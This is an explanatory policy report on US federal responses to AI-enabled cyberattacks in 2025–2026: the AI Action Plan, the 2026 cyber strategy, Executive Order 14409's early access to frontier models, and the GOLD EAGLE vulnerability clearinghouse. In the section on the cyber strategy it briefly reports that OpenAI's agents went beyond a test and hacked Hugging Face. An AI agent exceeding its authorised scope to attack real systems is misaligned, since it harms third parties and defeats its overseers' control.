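The tool is equally effective in every row, but total break-ins only fall back to 100 once 625 utilities have it. If AI multiplies break-ins by k and the tool stops a share s of them, the share of utilities that must adopt it to keep the total from rising is (1 − 1/k) ÷ s. Here that is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. If AI multiplied break-ins by more than five, even universal adoption would not be enough. Utilities without the tool suffer twice as many break-ins as before, however many other utilities adopt it, and they are likely to be the ones with the least money.

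### The warning about frontier models

The plan is less optimistic about AI and cyberattacks in its chapter on international security. It says the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", and lists cyberattacks alongside chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It adds that because the United States leads in AI, the risks in American models are probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess".

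This is compatible with the optimistic passage if defenders make good use of the lead. An American company could build a model that is very good at finding flaws, and American operators could use it to fix their own systems. By the time a hostile state had a similar model, there would be less for it to attack. But the plan does not connect the two passages this way. It asks the government to study what new models can do, but does not ask anyone to give infrastructure operators early access to those models or time to prepare.

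The American lead may also be too short for defenders to patch the flaws that AI models find. CSIS reported in 2026 that most assessments put China less than a year away from models with comparable cyber abilities, if it did not have them already. Health care organizations patch so slowly that a flaw found by an American model at the start of a one-year lead could easily still be open at the end. Criminals may not have to wait for a comparable foreign model, since some can use American models as ordinary customers.

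### What the measures would do

The plan's cyber measures are mostly about protecting AI systems.

| Measure | Who would lead | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Information-sharing center for AI threats (AI-ISAC) | Homeland Security, with CAISI and the National Cyber Director | Warn operators, possibly about attacks that use AI as well as attacks on AI |
| Guidance on AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats | Homeland Security | Mainly protect AI systems |
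| Sharing of AI vulnerabilities known to agencies | Federal agencies | Protect AI systems |
| Secure-by-design toolkits and an intelligence standard | Defense Department and Director of National Intelligence | Protect the government's AI systems |
| AI in incident response | NIST, CAISI and CISA | Mainly limit the damage when AI systems fail |
| Evaluation of frontier models | CAISI | Find out how much models could help attackers, and look for hidden flaws in foreign ones |

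An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) collects threat reports from companies in a sector, such as water or finance, and sends warnings back to them. Cybersecurity Dive expected that in the AI version, AI companies would share what they knew about threats with each other and the government, and federal agencies would then alert operators to threats such as self-directing malware or a vulnerability in a widely used model. This would help defenders counter AI-enabled attacks whether or not they used AI themselves.

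The AI Action Plan called for CISA to revise its playbooks, the standard procedures that agencies follow after a break-in or the discovery of a flaw. The revised playbooks would require an agency's head of information security to consult its chief AI officer, among others. The plan also called for including AI in response teams' "technical capabilities", such as the portable kits they take to a victim's site. That might mean giving the teams AI tools for investigations. If so, this measure comes closest of those in the plan to helping defenders use AI.

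None of the plan's measures would pay for an AI defense tool at a power company or a hospital, or help its staff run one. The plan says operators can stay ahead by adopting AI, but its measures imply only that operators will adopt AI anyway, and that the government should make adoption safer and keep operators informed.

### Support for open models

The AI Action Plan called for a "supportive environment" for open models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and recommended that the Commerce Department encourage small and medium-sized businesses to use them. This recommendation is outside the plan's cyber passages, but it might help poorer defenders more than any other in the plan. The plan described the decision to release a model openly as "fundamentally up to the developer".

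The AI Action Plan argued that many businesses and governments have data too sensitive to send to the company behind a closed model. This applies well to security. A utility's list of unpatched machines would help an attacker, and with an open model the utility can analyze the list on its own computers. It pays no license fee and does not depend on one supplier, but it still needs hardware and people who can run the model, so free weights remove only part of the cost.

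Open models also help attackers, who may be able to remove the safeguards, as Biden's 2023 executive order warned. The developer cannot monitor how attackers use the model, cut off their access, or withdraw the copies they have downloaded. Open release also undermines the plan's idea that American models are a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have, because a foreign government can download an open American model on the day it is released.

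How much an American open model would help attackers depends largely on what they can already get. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025) calls open models a national security imperative and says the Chinese company DeepSeek revived the debate over them in early 2025 with its R1 model. If a foreign model of similar ability is already free to download, an American release gives attackers little new and gives defenders a domestic alternative. If the American model is much better at finding and exploiting flaws, its release could seriously harm operators who patch slowly. CAISI's evaluations could help distinguish these cases, but the plan does not make federal support for a release depend on them, and its passage on open models does not mention cyberattacks.

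The dispute over open models had intensified by mid-2026. The Wilson Center reports that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, repeatedly called open models inherently unsafe, and that Nvidia and other companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance in response. The alliance launched on July 27, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) describes its aim as an "open defense stack for agents". Both sides have commercial reasons for their views, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open ones.

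### Reactions

Early reactions were largely positive, according to CSET. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, praised the White House for treating cybersecurity as "a foundational priority" in all three parts of the plan. Shaun Ee of IAPS welcomed the secure-by-design language and the AI-ISAC, and his colleague Christopher Covino said it would be a shame to invest enormously in AI only for a foreign power to steal or sabotage it. This praise is mostly for protecting AI, so it does little to support the claim that adopting AI will keep infrastructure operators ahead of attackers.

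Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology liked the increased attention to the security of AI systems but found the plan "highly unbalanced" in favor of promoting the technology. Daniel Bardenstein, a former CISA official, told CyberScoop that the lack of a "dedicated pillar for security and trust" was a fundamental blind spot. His complaint is partly about layout, because the plan makes many security recommendations under other headings. CyberScoop also asked who would pay, which was harder to answer.

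Others doubted that agencies could do the work. Cybersecurity Dive warned that layoffs at CISA could make an AI-ISAC harder to manage, and said that CAISI was struggling as NIST lost researchers. The Emerging Technology Observatory pointed out that many of the recommendations build on existing arrangements, such as those for sharing vulnerabilities. It added that these often rely on government money and that recent cuts might weaken them.

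### The missing AI-ISAC

By late 2026, Homeland Security had apparently still not opened the AI-ISAC. On February 3, 2026, Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, told reporters that there was only "a pre-decisional memo" and that he knew of no launch date. More than six months after the plan gave Homeland Security the lead on the center, officials were still considering several options and looking for the right balance between government and industry leadership, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

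Some in the industry doubted that the new center was necessary. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from IT-ISAC, the ISAC for information technology companies, argued that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up a separate center for phishing. Existing ISACs already shared intelligence about AI threats, and nothing prevented the government from giving them more. The IT-ISAC has an interest in avoiding a rival, but its argument has merit. A new center would be worth having mainly if it provided information that the others lack, such as what AI developers learn about customers who misuse their models.

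While officials discussed the new center, an older one, the MS-ISAC, lost its federal funding. The MS-ISAC shares threat intelligence with state and local governments. In a letter published by Senate Democrats (2026), Senator Charles Schumer complained that Homeland Security had suspended the funding in 2025 and said there "could not be a worse time" to undercut the center. He asked the department for a national plan on AI-enabled hacking by July 1. State and local governments are among the defenders with the least to spend. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) reports that a significant share of local governments have fewer than five dedicated security employees.

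That pilot lets state and local governments and infrastructure organizations try using AI to find vulnerabilities and decide which to fix first, which is close to what the plan's argument called for. But it came from a nonprofit and a company, as the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced in September. In August, more than 100 organizations had asked governments and AI developers to give operators short of resources funding, tools and access to models, according to CircleID's *More Than 100 Organizations Call for Global Surge in AI-Assisted Cyber Defense*.

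Companies also had legal reasons not to disclose attacks. A 2015 law provides the main protections for companies that share cyber threat information. As of July 2026, it was due to expire on September 30, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). In November, associations of infrastructure operators were still asking Congress for a ten-year renewal, which they called urgent because of AI, according to Geller's *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (2026). Homeland Security had meanwhile set up a new council for talks with infrastructure companies, but without its predecessor's liability protections, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. An AI-ISAC would depend on the same companies' willingness to share information.

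### The rest of the plan after a year

The Wilson Center's audit found that by August 27, 2026, agencies had completed seven of the 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54. Nine more were in progress, and the status of the other 33 could not be determined from public information. The published account of the audit does not mention the AI-ISAC or CISA's playbooks.

Model evaluation had progressed further than the other cyber measures. CAISI had published assessments of several foreign models, including a preliminary study of cyber abilities with the UK's AI Security Institute. It also led an interagency group that tests models for national security risks and was still expanding in May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. This progress was only partly due to the plan. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action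 Plan* (2026) shows that the Commerce Secretary had assigned CAISI to evaluate cyber risks in June 2025, a month before the plan came out. The Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies used the results, for example to protect infrastructure.

In October 2026, CISA, the NSA and other agencies issued voluntary security guidance for developers of frontier models, which would be of little use to a water utility. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as the government's most detailed guidance on the closed environments in which developers test models.

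By the plan's first anniversary, the White House was responding to AI's cyber abilities with measures that were not in the plan. In June 2026 it restricted foreign access to an Anthropic model and ordered a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Whitford and Dress (2026) wrote in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the plan's emphasis on national security now seemed prescient, but that the administration's approach to vulnerabilities had "veered" from the plan.

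That autumn it was still unsettled who would collect reports of AI-enabled attacks. On November 12 a White House task force on AI discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report such attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). CISA, the agency with the closest ties to these organizations, had no visible place on the task force. Experts told Geller in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) that the group could struggle without CISA.

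## The national cyber strategy and the White House meeting on AI defense, March 2026

The White House's AI Action Plan had presented AI as a tool that power companies and hospitals could use to protect themselves. On March 6, 2026, the White House announced in one sentence of *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) that the government would also use AI in its own operations against attackers. Five days later, officials met technology companies to discuss AI for federal cyber defense, and their published summary implies that attackers had gained the advantage.

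### Six pillars, with adversaries first

The strategy has about five pages of text and six pillars. The first is "Shape Adversary Behavior", and the others cover regulation, federal networks, critical infrastructure, emerging technologies and the workforce. Under the first pillar, the White House promised to use defensive and offensive operations and to defeat attackers before they break in. It also promised to "unleash the private sector" by giving companies incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks.

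Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable said in CSO Online's *Trump’s cyber strategy emphasizes offensive operations, deregulation, AI* (2026) that earlier public strategies had usually referred to offense only lightly. The policy on offense had changed less than the public language. In RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?* (2026), a set of expert comments from a London think tank, Erica Lonergan traces the policy to 2018, when the first Trump administration adopted a more proactive approach called "defend forward". The Biden administration kept that approach. The Strategist's *Washington’s 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations* also says that what is new is the openness about offense.

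### What the White House promised to do with AI

The main AI promises are in the third and fifth pillars.

| Pillar | Promise | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Federal networks | Adopt AI-powered security products to defend networks and "deter intrusions at scale" | Defense |
| 5. Emerging technologies | Use AI tools to "detect, divert, and deceive" attackers | Mainly defense |
| 5. Emerging technologies | Adopt and promote agentic AI to "securely scale network defense and disruption" | Defense and operations against attackers |
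| 5. Emerging technologies | Secure AI models, data and data centers | Protection of AI systems |
| 5. Emerging technologies | Oppose foreign AI platforms that censor or mislead users | Neither attack nor defense |

Agentic AI carries out multi-step tasks by itself. The White House did not define "disruption", but elsewhere in the strategy it used "disrupt" for action against adversaries' networks and campaigns. It probably meant that AI agents would help Americans break into attackers' systems or disable them. The White House (2026) announcement also mentioned using American cyber capabilities for "both offensive and defensive missions".

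Obama's 2016 report mentioned that AI would serve offense, but then discussed defense. The main federal cyber policies from 2023 to 2025 mostly treated AI that could attack computer systems as a danger. Biden's 2023 order, for example, listed "powerful offensive cyber operations" among the reasons to watch a model closely. In 2026 the White House publicly claimed a similar ability for its own use.

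That promise makes sense only if AI helps people who break into computer systems, at least when they work for the US government. Foreign governments and criminals could presumably benefit in the same way, but the strategy does not mention attackers who use AI. Ferren criticized this omission in *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran, and the Threats*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. He also thought the White House had ignored the gap between what AI agents could do and the operations it envisioned. The second criticism lost much of its force in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents went beyond a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Starks (2026), in *National cyber director*.

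The pillar on critical infrastructure does not mention AI, although the AI Action Plan's main cyber argument was about infrastructure. In late September 2026, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that the government was working with industry to bring AI into infrastructure security, Starks reports. On October 1 he described two pilot programs, one involving defense infrastructure and the other rural hospitals.

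### The contrast with Biden's 2023 strategy

The Biden administration's strategy of March 2023 concentrated on who should be responsible for security. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) describes shifting the burden away from individuals, small businesses and local governments and placing more of it on companies better able to reduce the risk, including software makers. Vumetric's *US government puts cybersecurity at forefront with newly announced National Strategy* (2023) quotes the goal of a digital world in which defense would be "overwhelmingly easier, cheaper, and more effective". The strategy explicitly aimed to tip the offense-defense balance toward defenders, and better software was a large part of the plan.

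The Biden and Trump strategies overlap. Both had a pillar on disrupting attackers, and James Lewis writes in the RUSI collection that the Biden administration had barely begun to act on regulation by 2024. But in 2026 the White House promised to cut compliance burdens and expected companies to use that freedom to respond faster to threats. Pia Hüsch, another contributor, called Biden's strategy the bolder of the two and objected that Trump's relied on tools from loosely regulated technology companies to fix what such companies had built.

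AI could help software makers remove flaws before they sell a product, but they need a reason to pay for that work. Ferren argues that companies spend too little on security because customers and the public bear much of the cost of a breach. He sees little evidence that companies will spend the money they save on compliance on security.

### The meeting of March 11

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) held the meeting next to the White House, working with the council of federal agencies' information security chiefs. OMB oversees how agencies spend money and run their technology. Officials from the National Security Council, the Departments of Homeland Security, Justice and State, and the National Cyber Director's office led the discussion. Staff from a few agencies described how they used AI. Companies, which the official summary does not name, demonstrated tools for monitoring networks,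 hunting for intruders and investigating break-ins.

OMB's *Readout of the White House Convening on Artificial Intelligence for Cyber Defense* (2026) said that adversaries were using automation and AI for attacks that "outpace traditional defenses", and that agencies therefore had to "shift the advantage back to cyber defense". This is one of the clearest federal statements that attackers hold the advantage. Less than eight months earlier, the White House's AI Action Plan had said that infrastructure operators could "stay ahead" by adopting AI.

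The word "back" is odd, because specialists have long thought that attackers start with the advantage. The officials may have meant that AI had helped defenders first, as Withers also judged, or they may not have chosen the word that carefully.

OMB claimed only that attackers with AI were outpacing *traditional* defenses, which leaves open what happens when defenders have AI too. The officials evidently thought that defenders could then regain the lead, since they called AI a "critical opportunity" to transform cyber defense. They also had a reason to emphasize the threat, because they wanted agencies to adopt AI tools faster.

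The readout contains no binding tasks, deadlines or money. OMB urged agencies to prepare faster and drew several lessons from the discussion:

- Agencies still had uneven control over basic matters such as knowing which machines they own and who can log in to them, and this limited what AI tools could do.
- AI tools must work with data that stays in many separate agencies.
- Faster purchasing and security approval would help agencies get new tools.
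- People must still supervise cyber operations.
- AI tools bring weaknesses of their own, such as manipulated models and unreliable data.

The first lesson matters most for the balance between attackers and defenders, because a tool that monitors for intruders cannot protect a machine that nobody knows is on the network. Basic security failures also help unskilled attackers who have AI. The Government Accountability Office's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a February 2026 attack by someone with little skill who used commercial AI services. The attacker got in with stolen passwords, on devices that had weak passwords and no second login check.

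The meeting was mostly about detecting and investigating intruders, and its stated topics did not include patching. Better tools for detection and investigation would limit the damage from an unpatched flaw but would not fix the flaw.

Alder reports for FedScoop that OMB officials were identifying a "small set" of cyber uses of AI, which they hoped to test and then spread from one agency to the next. In MeriTalk's *OMB Says Compliance Still Slows AI Cyber Deployment*, an OMB official said the office was working with agencies to remove "compliance bottlenecks". Todd Hemmen of the FBI warned in the same article that the fastest intruders now went from breaking in to stealing data in minutes, when it had once taken days, and that agencies without AI defenses were "well behind the curve". Another FBI official had judged in February 2024 that AI's benefits for cybersecurity probably exceeded the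 threats.

### Whether disruption can make up for slow patching

The strategy expects attackers to do less harm, even to organizations whose systems have old flaws, if they lose servers, money and safe places to work. It does not mention patches.

Disruption can help such organizations. In the earlier invented example with AI on both sides, the exposure lasted 29 days. If American operators disable the attacker's servers and the attacker loses 10 days rebuilding them, the exposure falls to 19 days. A second attacker whose servers still work has all 29 days, but faster installation would protect the defender against both.

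Disruption looks better against ordinary crime, because each week a gang is offline means fewer victims. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 gangs each break into one organization a week, or 1,040 a year.

| Invented case | Takedowns a year | Weeks offline after each | Break-ins prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 12 | 120 |
| AI helps only the government | 40 | 12 | 480 |
| AI helps the government and the gangs | 40 | 3 | 120 |

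In the last row, AI lets the government carry out four times as many takedowns, but the gangs also rebuild four times as fast, so the government prevents no more break-ins than before. If AI also let each gang attack more often while online, the total number of break-ins would rise. AI-assisted disruption helps to the extent that AI speeds up takedowns more than it speeds up recovery, and the White House gave no reason to expect that it would.

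Operations against foreign networks have required a lot of skilled labor, which the government lacks. Ferren doubts that Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, can support the war with Iran and run more campaigns against hackers at the same time. AI agents might ease that shortage, but criminals also lack skilled staff, so agents might help them too.

Uren (2026), in *Trump's Cyber Strategy… Great, Amazing, The Best Yet*, asked whether aggressive offense could compensate for "lukewarm" defense. He called even very effective takedowns "speed bumps rather than roadblocks". His example was Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that has targeted American infrastructure. The US government took down its botnet, a network of hijacked devices, but did not stop the group for good. Uren still supported such operations because he thought slowing adversaries was about the best anyone could hope for.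 He doubted the administration's commitment to the rest of the strategy, given its cuts to CISA's staff and the Defense Department's decision that month to label Anthropic a supply chain risk.

Emily Harding made a fuller case for the approach in CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?*. She argued that the United States had long accepted cyberattacks as routine and needed to restore deterrence. She also wrote that the winner of the race for AI-enabled offense would gain "a significant, if temporary, advantage". That advantage is over other countries, and the United States could have the best AI attackers and still have hospitals that are easy to break into.

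Harding called defense a "no-fail mission" because leaders who fear for their own power grid and hospitals will hesitate to retaliate. By that reasoning, slow patching at home makes the first pillar harder to carry out. She also thought the United States would struggle to win a contest of cyberattacks alone, because its adversaries attack water systems and hospitals and it will not. She therefore welcomed the White House's promise to respond by other means too.

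### Private companies as attackers

The main measure that followed from the first pillar was the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum Trump signed on August 12. It sets up a program for private companies to spy on, disrupt or destroy foreign criminal groups' systems. Officials must vet the companies and approve every operation in writing. They may also require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company forfeits if it breaks its contract.

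The memorandum credits American companies with giving the country "a critical offensive cyber advantage", but its public text does not mention AI. The only related instruction is to use automation to streamline the program's administration. The public therefore still could not tell how the government planned to use AI agents for disruption, though a classified annex may cover this.

Some supporters of offensive operations had wanted companies to stay out of them. The Cipher Brief's *Trump’s Cyber Strategy Is a Strong Playbook* (2026), an article from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, praised the first pillar but argued that companies should only build tools and defend networks, because the government might otherwise lose control over escalation. The memorandum partly addresses this concern by requiring federal approval and excluding groups that belong to a foreign government or work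 wholly under its direction.

The exclusion is also hard to apply. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* points out that many criminal groups have some connection to a state, and that working out which ones do could take months, by which time the chance to act may have passed. The memorandum tells officials to assume a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise, which saves time but makes it more likely that a company will attack a state-backed group by mistake. If that state retaliated, organizations that patch slowly would be among the easiest targets. AI agents could speed up the attack without necessarily helping officials determine sooner whether a group has state ties.

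### Whether anyone can test the strategy

The White House wrote that the strategy's six pillars would guide "measures for success", but published no such measures with it. Lewis notes that the strategy makes no agency responsible for the actions it promises. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) reports that Cairncross had said an action plan would accompany the strategy, but that none did. Harding says that an implementation plan existed, but that much of it was classified.

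The strategy's brevity has defenders. Conrad Prince, also writing for RUSI, thought it had a much clearer sense of urgency and priority than Britain's 130-page strategy and combined security and offensive operations more coherently. Lewis, who was more critical, agreed that past administrations had been too fond of writing long strategies and too slow to carry them out. A short statement can also be enough to warn adversaries, one of the White House's aims.

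The promise to use AI to "deter intrusions at scale" could be tested if the White House said how many intrusions agencies suffered in 2025 and how far it expected the number to fall. To measure disruption, it could report how long hacking groups stayed offline after a takedown and how many victims they had before and after. Without such figures, officials could call a fall in attacks successful deterrence and cite a rise as a reason for further operations.

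Some of the necessary data would come from a rule requiring infrastructure operators to report serious incidents. Cybersecurity Dive reported in March 2026 that the administration had also delayed that rule to hear more from industry.

Within months, after new AI models had increased the pressure on defenders, the White House gave agencies more specific tasks. Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave CISA 30 days to issue binding directives to speed up the defense of civilian federal systems. In July, the White House (2026) announced GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse meant to help companies and open-source projects patch vulnerabilities faster.

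## Executive Order 14409 and the plan to give defenders a head start, June 2026

Anthropic gave some defenders a head start before the government had a plan for one. In April 2026 it announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model could exploit vulnerabilities in major operating systems and applications without human help. It withheld the model from the public but shared it with 50 organizations, which used it to find and patch flaws in their software, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. Anthropic called this Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar program called Daybreak. Each company chose which businesses and government agencies could use its strongest models, according to the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

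Federal officials considered several ways to gain more influence. In late April the National Cyber Director's office met with technology companies and trade groups to discuss Mythos and similar models. The office was also discussing whether to require the Pentagon to test AI models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that some officials wanted the government to get new models first but not to block their release.

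The final order is close to that last idea. In May, Trump abandoned a draft that gave the government 90 days with a new model. The version he signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

### From a classified test to early access

In section 3 of Executive Order 14409, the White House gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

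1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber abilities pass a threshold set by a classified test. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and others.
2. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
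3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The developer then decides when to release the model more widely. Participation is voluntary, and section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorizes compulsory licensing or approval before release.

Section 2 covers what defenders do with the flaws they find. The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. It would stop participants from duplicating one another's searches, confirm the flaws they found, and coordinate patch distribution. CISA had 30 days to issue binding operational directives and other guidance. It also had to help agencies, local governments, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where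 appropriate".

The order also directed the Office of Management and Budget to look for existing grant money that could go to developers of AI vulnerability detection. Such grants would pay for finding flaws but not for installing patches.

### The belief behind the order

The order does not say whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order presents AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

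The order's measures imply a more definite view. Giving selected defenders a new model first makes most sense if AI helps whoever has it first, and if defenders can use a temporary lead to remove flaws permanently. An official who thought AI always helped defenders more would want everyone to have the model immediately, while one who thought it always helped attackers more would try to keep it from the public for good rather than briefly delay it. The National Academies' experts made a similar forecast that month, with attackers ahead in the near term and defenders possibly ahead later.

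Officials publicly disagreed about who was already ahead. When the clearinghouse opened in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised to use frontier AI to "stay ahead of our adversaries", according to the White House. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that two CISA officials, Chris Butera and Jonathan Spring, had written a month earlier that defenders were "already struggling to keep up". Spring, who had argued in 2023 that AI was a type of software, now also warned that the technology helped both researchers and adversaries find flaws much faster.

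### How much a head start can achieve

The next table changes the installation time in the earlier invented example with AI on both sides, where a patch takes 1 day to write and an exploit takes 2 days to build. In this version, defenders find the flaw on the first day of a 30-day lead, and attackers learn nothing until the lead ends.

| Time to install the patch | Exposure without a lead | Exposure with a 30-day lead |
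|---|---|---|
| 3 days, CISA's new deadline for the most urgent flaws | 2 days | none |
| 30 days, as in the earlier example | 29 days | none |
| 43 days, the median time to fix known exploited flaws | 42 days | 12 days |
| 491 days, the health care average | 490 days | 460 days |

The 43-day figure, from a Verizon report that Butera and Spring cited, covers flaws on CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. In 2025 organizations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before. A month's lead would therefore help organizations that already patch fairly quickly much more than it would help a typical hospital.

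The order's 30-day period is for the government and ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners. The order sets no minimum time between that release and a public one, so it does not promise defenders a month's head start.

Installing patches faster cannot fully replace a head start. The security company Mandiant said in March 2026 that patches arrived an average of seven days after exploits, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). An organization that installed every patch immediately would still be exposed for about a week. Only finding flaws earlier or writing patches faster would close that gap, which is the best argument for the order's approach.

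Defenders' head start must also last long enough to be useful. An American developer can delay its own model, but attackers can use any model that is good enough. By August, open models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were close behind the best American ones (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*), and the order cannot delay those releases.

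Attackers must not learn of the flaws too soon, but patches can reveal them. CISA (2026) warned that AI might further shorten the time between a patch's release and an attack that uses the flaw. Open-source projects are particularly exposed because anyone can read their changes. Defenders can keep a lead by holding patches back until many users are ready to install them, but this delays protection for users who could have installed them at once.

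Another danger is that someone steals the model or the list of flaws from a trusted partner. In the spring of 2026, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to another 70 organizations, citing national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power. The risk of theft may explain this decision, which otherwise looks inconsistent with giving defenders a head start. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each partner independently has a 0.5% chance of a serious leak during the head start. With 50 partners, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. With 120, it is about 45%. But the 70 excluded organizations would have to rely on others to find the flaws in their systems.

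### CISA's patching directive

CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on June 10, eight days after Trump signed the order. It requires civilian federal agencies to judge the urgency of each flaw by whether the affected machine is reachable from the internet, whether an attacker can fully automate the attack, whether the attacker would gain control of the system, and whether attackers have already used the flaw. If all four are true, the agency must fix the flaw within three days and check whether someone has already broken in.

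Agencies may fix less dangerous flaws later. At one large agency that CISA studied, only 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. CISA hopes to get the most dangerous flaws fixed sooner without asking agencies to install every patch faster.

Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, said on LinkedIn that he expected three-day deadlines to be common. He doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. AI may well make these deadlines common, since a flaw becomes more urgent under the directive when attackers can automate its use. Agencies have until December 7, 2026, to comply with the new timelines, so it is too early to judge the results.

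CISA also encourages companies to follow the directive, but it cannot make a hospital or utility install a patch. Trump's order required CISA to help such organizations get tools but provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear how the government would fund expanded services for states and local authorities. Even with free access to a frontier model, a rural hospital would need people to check the model's findings and repair its systems. Cairncross described a pilot program for rural hospitals in October, which at least addresses the right group.

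### The GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse

The administration announced the clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, on July 14, twelve days after the order's deadline. It was already receiving vulnerability reports, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Officials said they would also use closed models such as Mythos to search for flaws.

Reports of software flaws enter through VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Software analyzes and ranks the reports, partly with AI, and sends them to the institute's CERT Coordination Center, which can alert the flawed product's makers before the flaw becomes public. Engineers from government and industry help decide which flaws to fix first. In July the administrators were still building a system for sharing details of flaws without leaks.

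Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, saw real value in this if the government did it well. Luta Security argues that AI now produces reports far faster than people can check them and fix the flaws. A clearinghouse that removed duplicates and confirmed the rest would save maintainers a lot of work. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security company Chainguard, thought the concern about false reports was probably a bit outdated, because organizations had become much better at filtering them. He saw more value in the government telling people about a flaw and what they could do about it.

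Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that the CERT Coordination Center did not have enough funding for the analysts such a large program needs. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months, which could use up a 30-day lead. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most researchers will keep reporting flaws directly to software makers, so the clearinghouse will receive only some of the reports.

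Alex Stamos, security chief at Corridor, argued that the clearinghouse was unnecessary. Private companies were already doing the work well, he said, and Congress had given CISA the government's part of it. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation, and Chainguard had all started their own coordination projects. His case is strongest against having the Treasury lead, since software makers already trust CISA and the CERT Coordination Center. The Treasury's main qualification seems to be its relationship with large banks, some of which were among the first users of Mythos. But the government knows more than private groups about which flaws foreign spies are likely to use, and that knowledge could help operators choose what to patch first.

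A central collection of unpatched flaws is also an obvious target. Moussouris asked why an attacker would break into a thousand software projects when one database might hold all their flaws. The government's security record gives some reason for concern. Luta Security notes that CISA access keys sat in a public code repository for six months, and *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports a breach of a Treasury system. The Treasury breach does not show that anyone reached GOLD EAGLE's reports, which come in through Carnegie Mellon's platform.

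Companies must also be willing to contribute to the clearinghouse. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, called participation one of its biggest possible challenges. A senior White House official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" unless Congress renewed the 2015 law on sharing threat information.

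Moussouris recommended that the government record a baseline immediately, because otherwise nobody would know whether the clearinghouse had helped. A useful baseline would include how long operators take to install patches, since the number of reports received or flaws confirmed could rise while hospitals stayed just as exposed to attack.

### The unpublished framework

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House said it had finished the early-access framework by the August deadline. On August 4, officials explained the framework at a meeting with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Nolan reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House announced no agreements.

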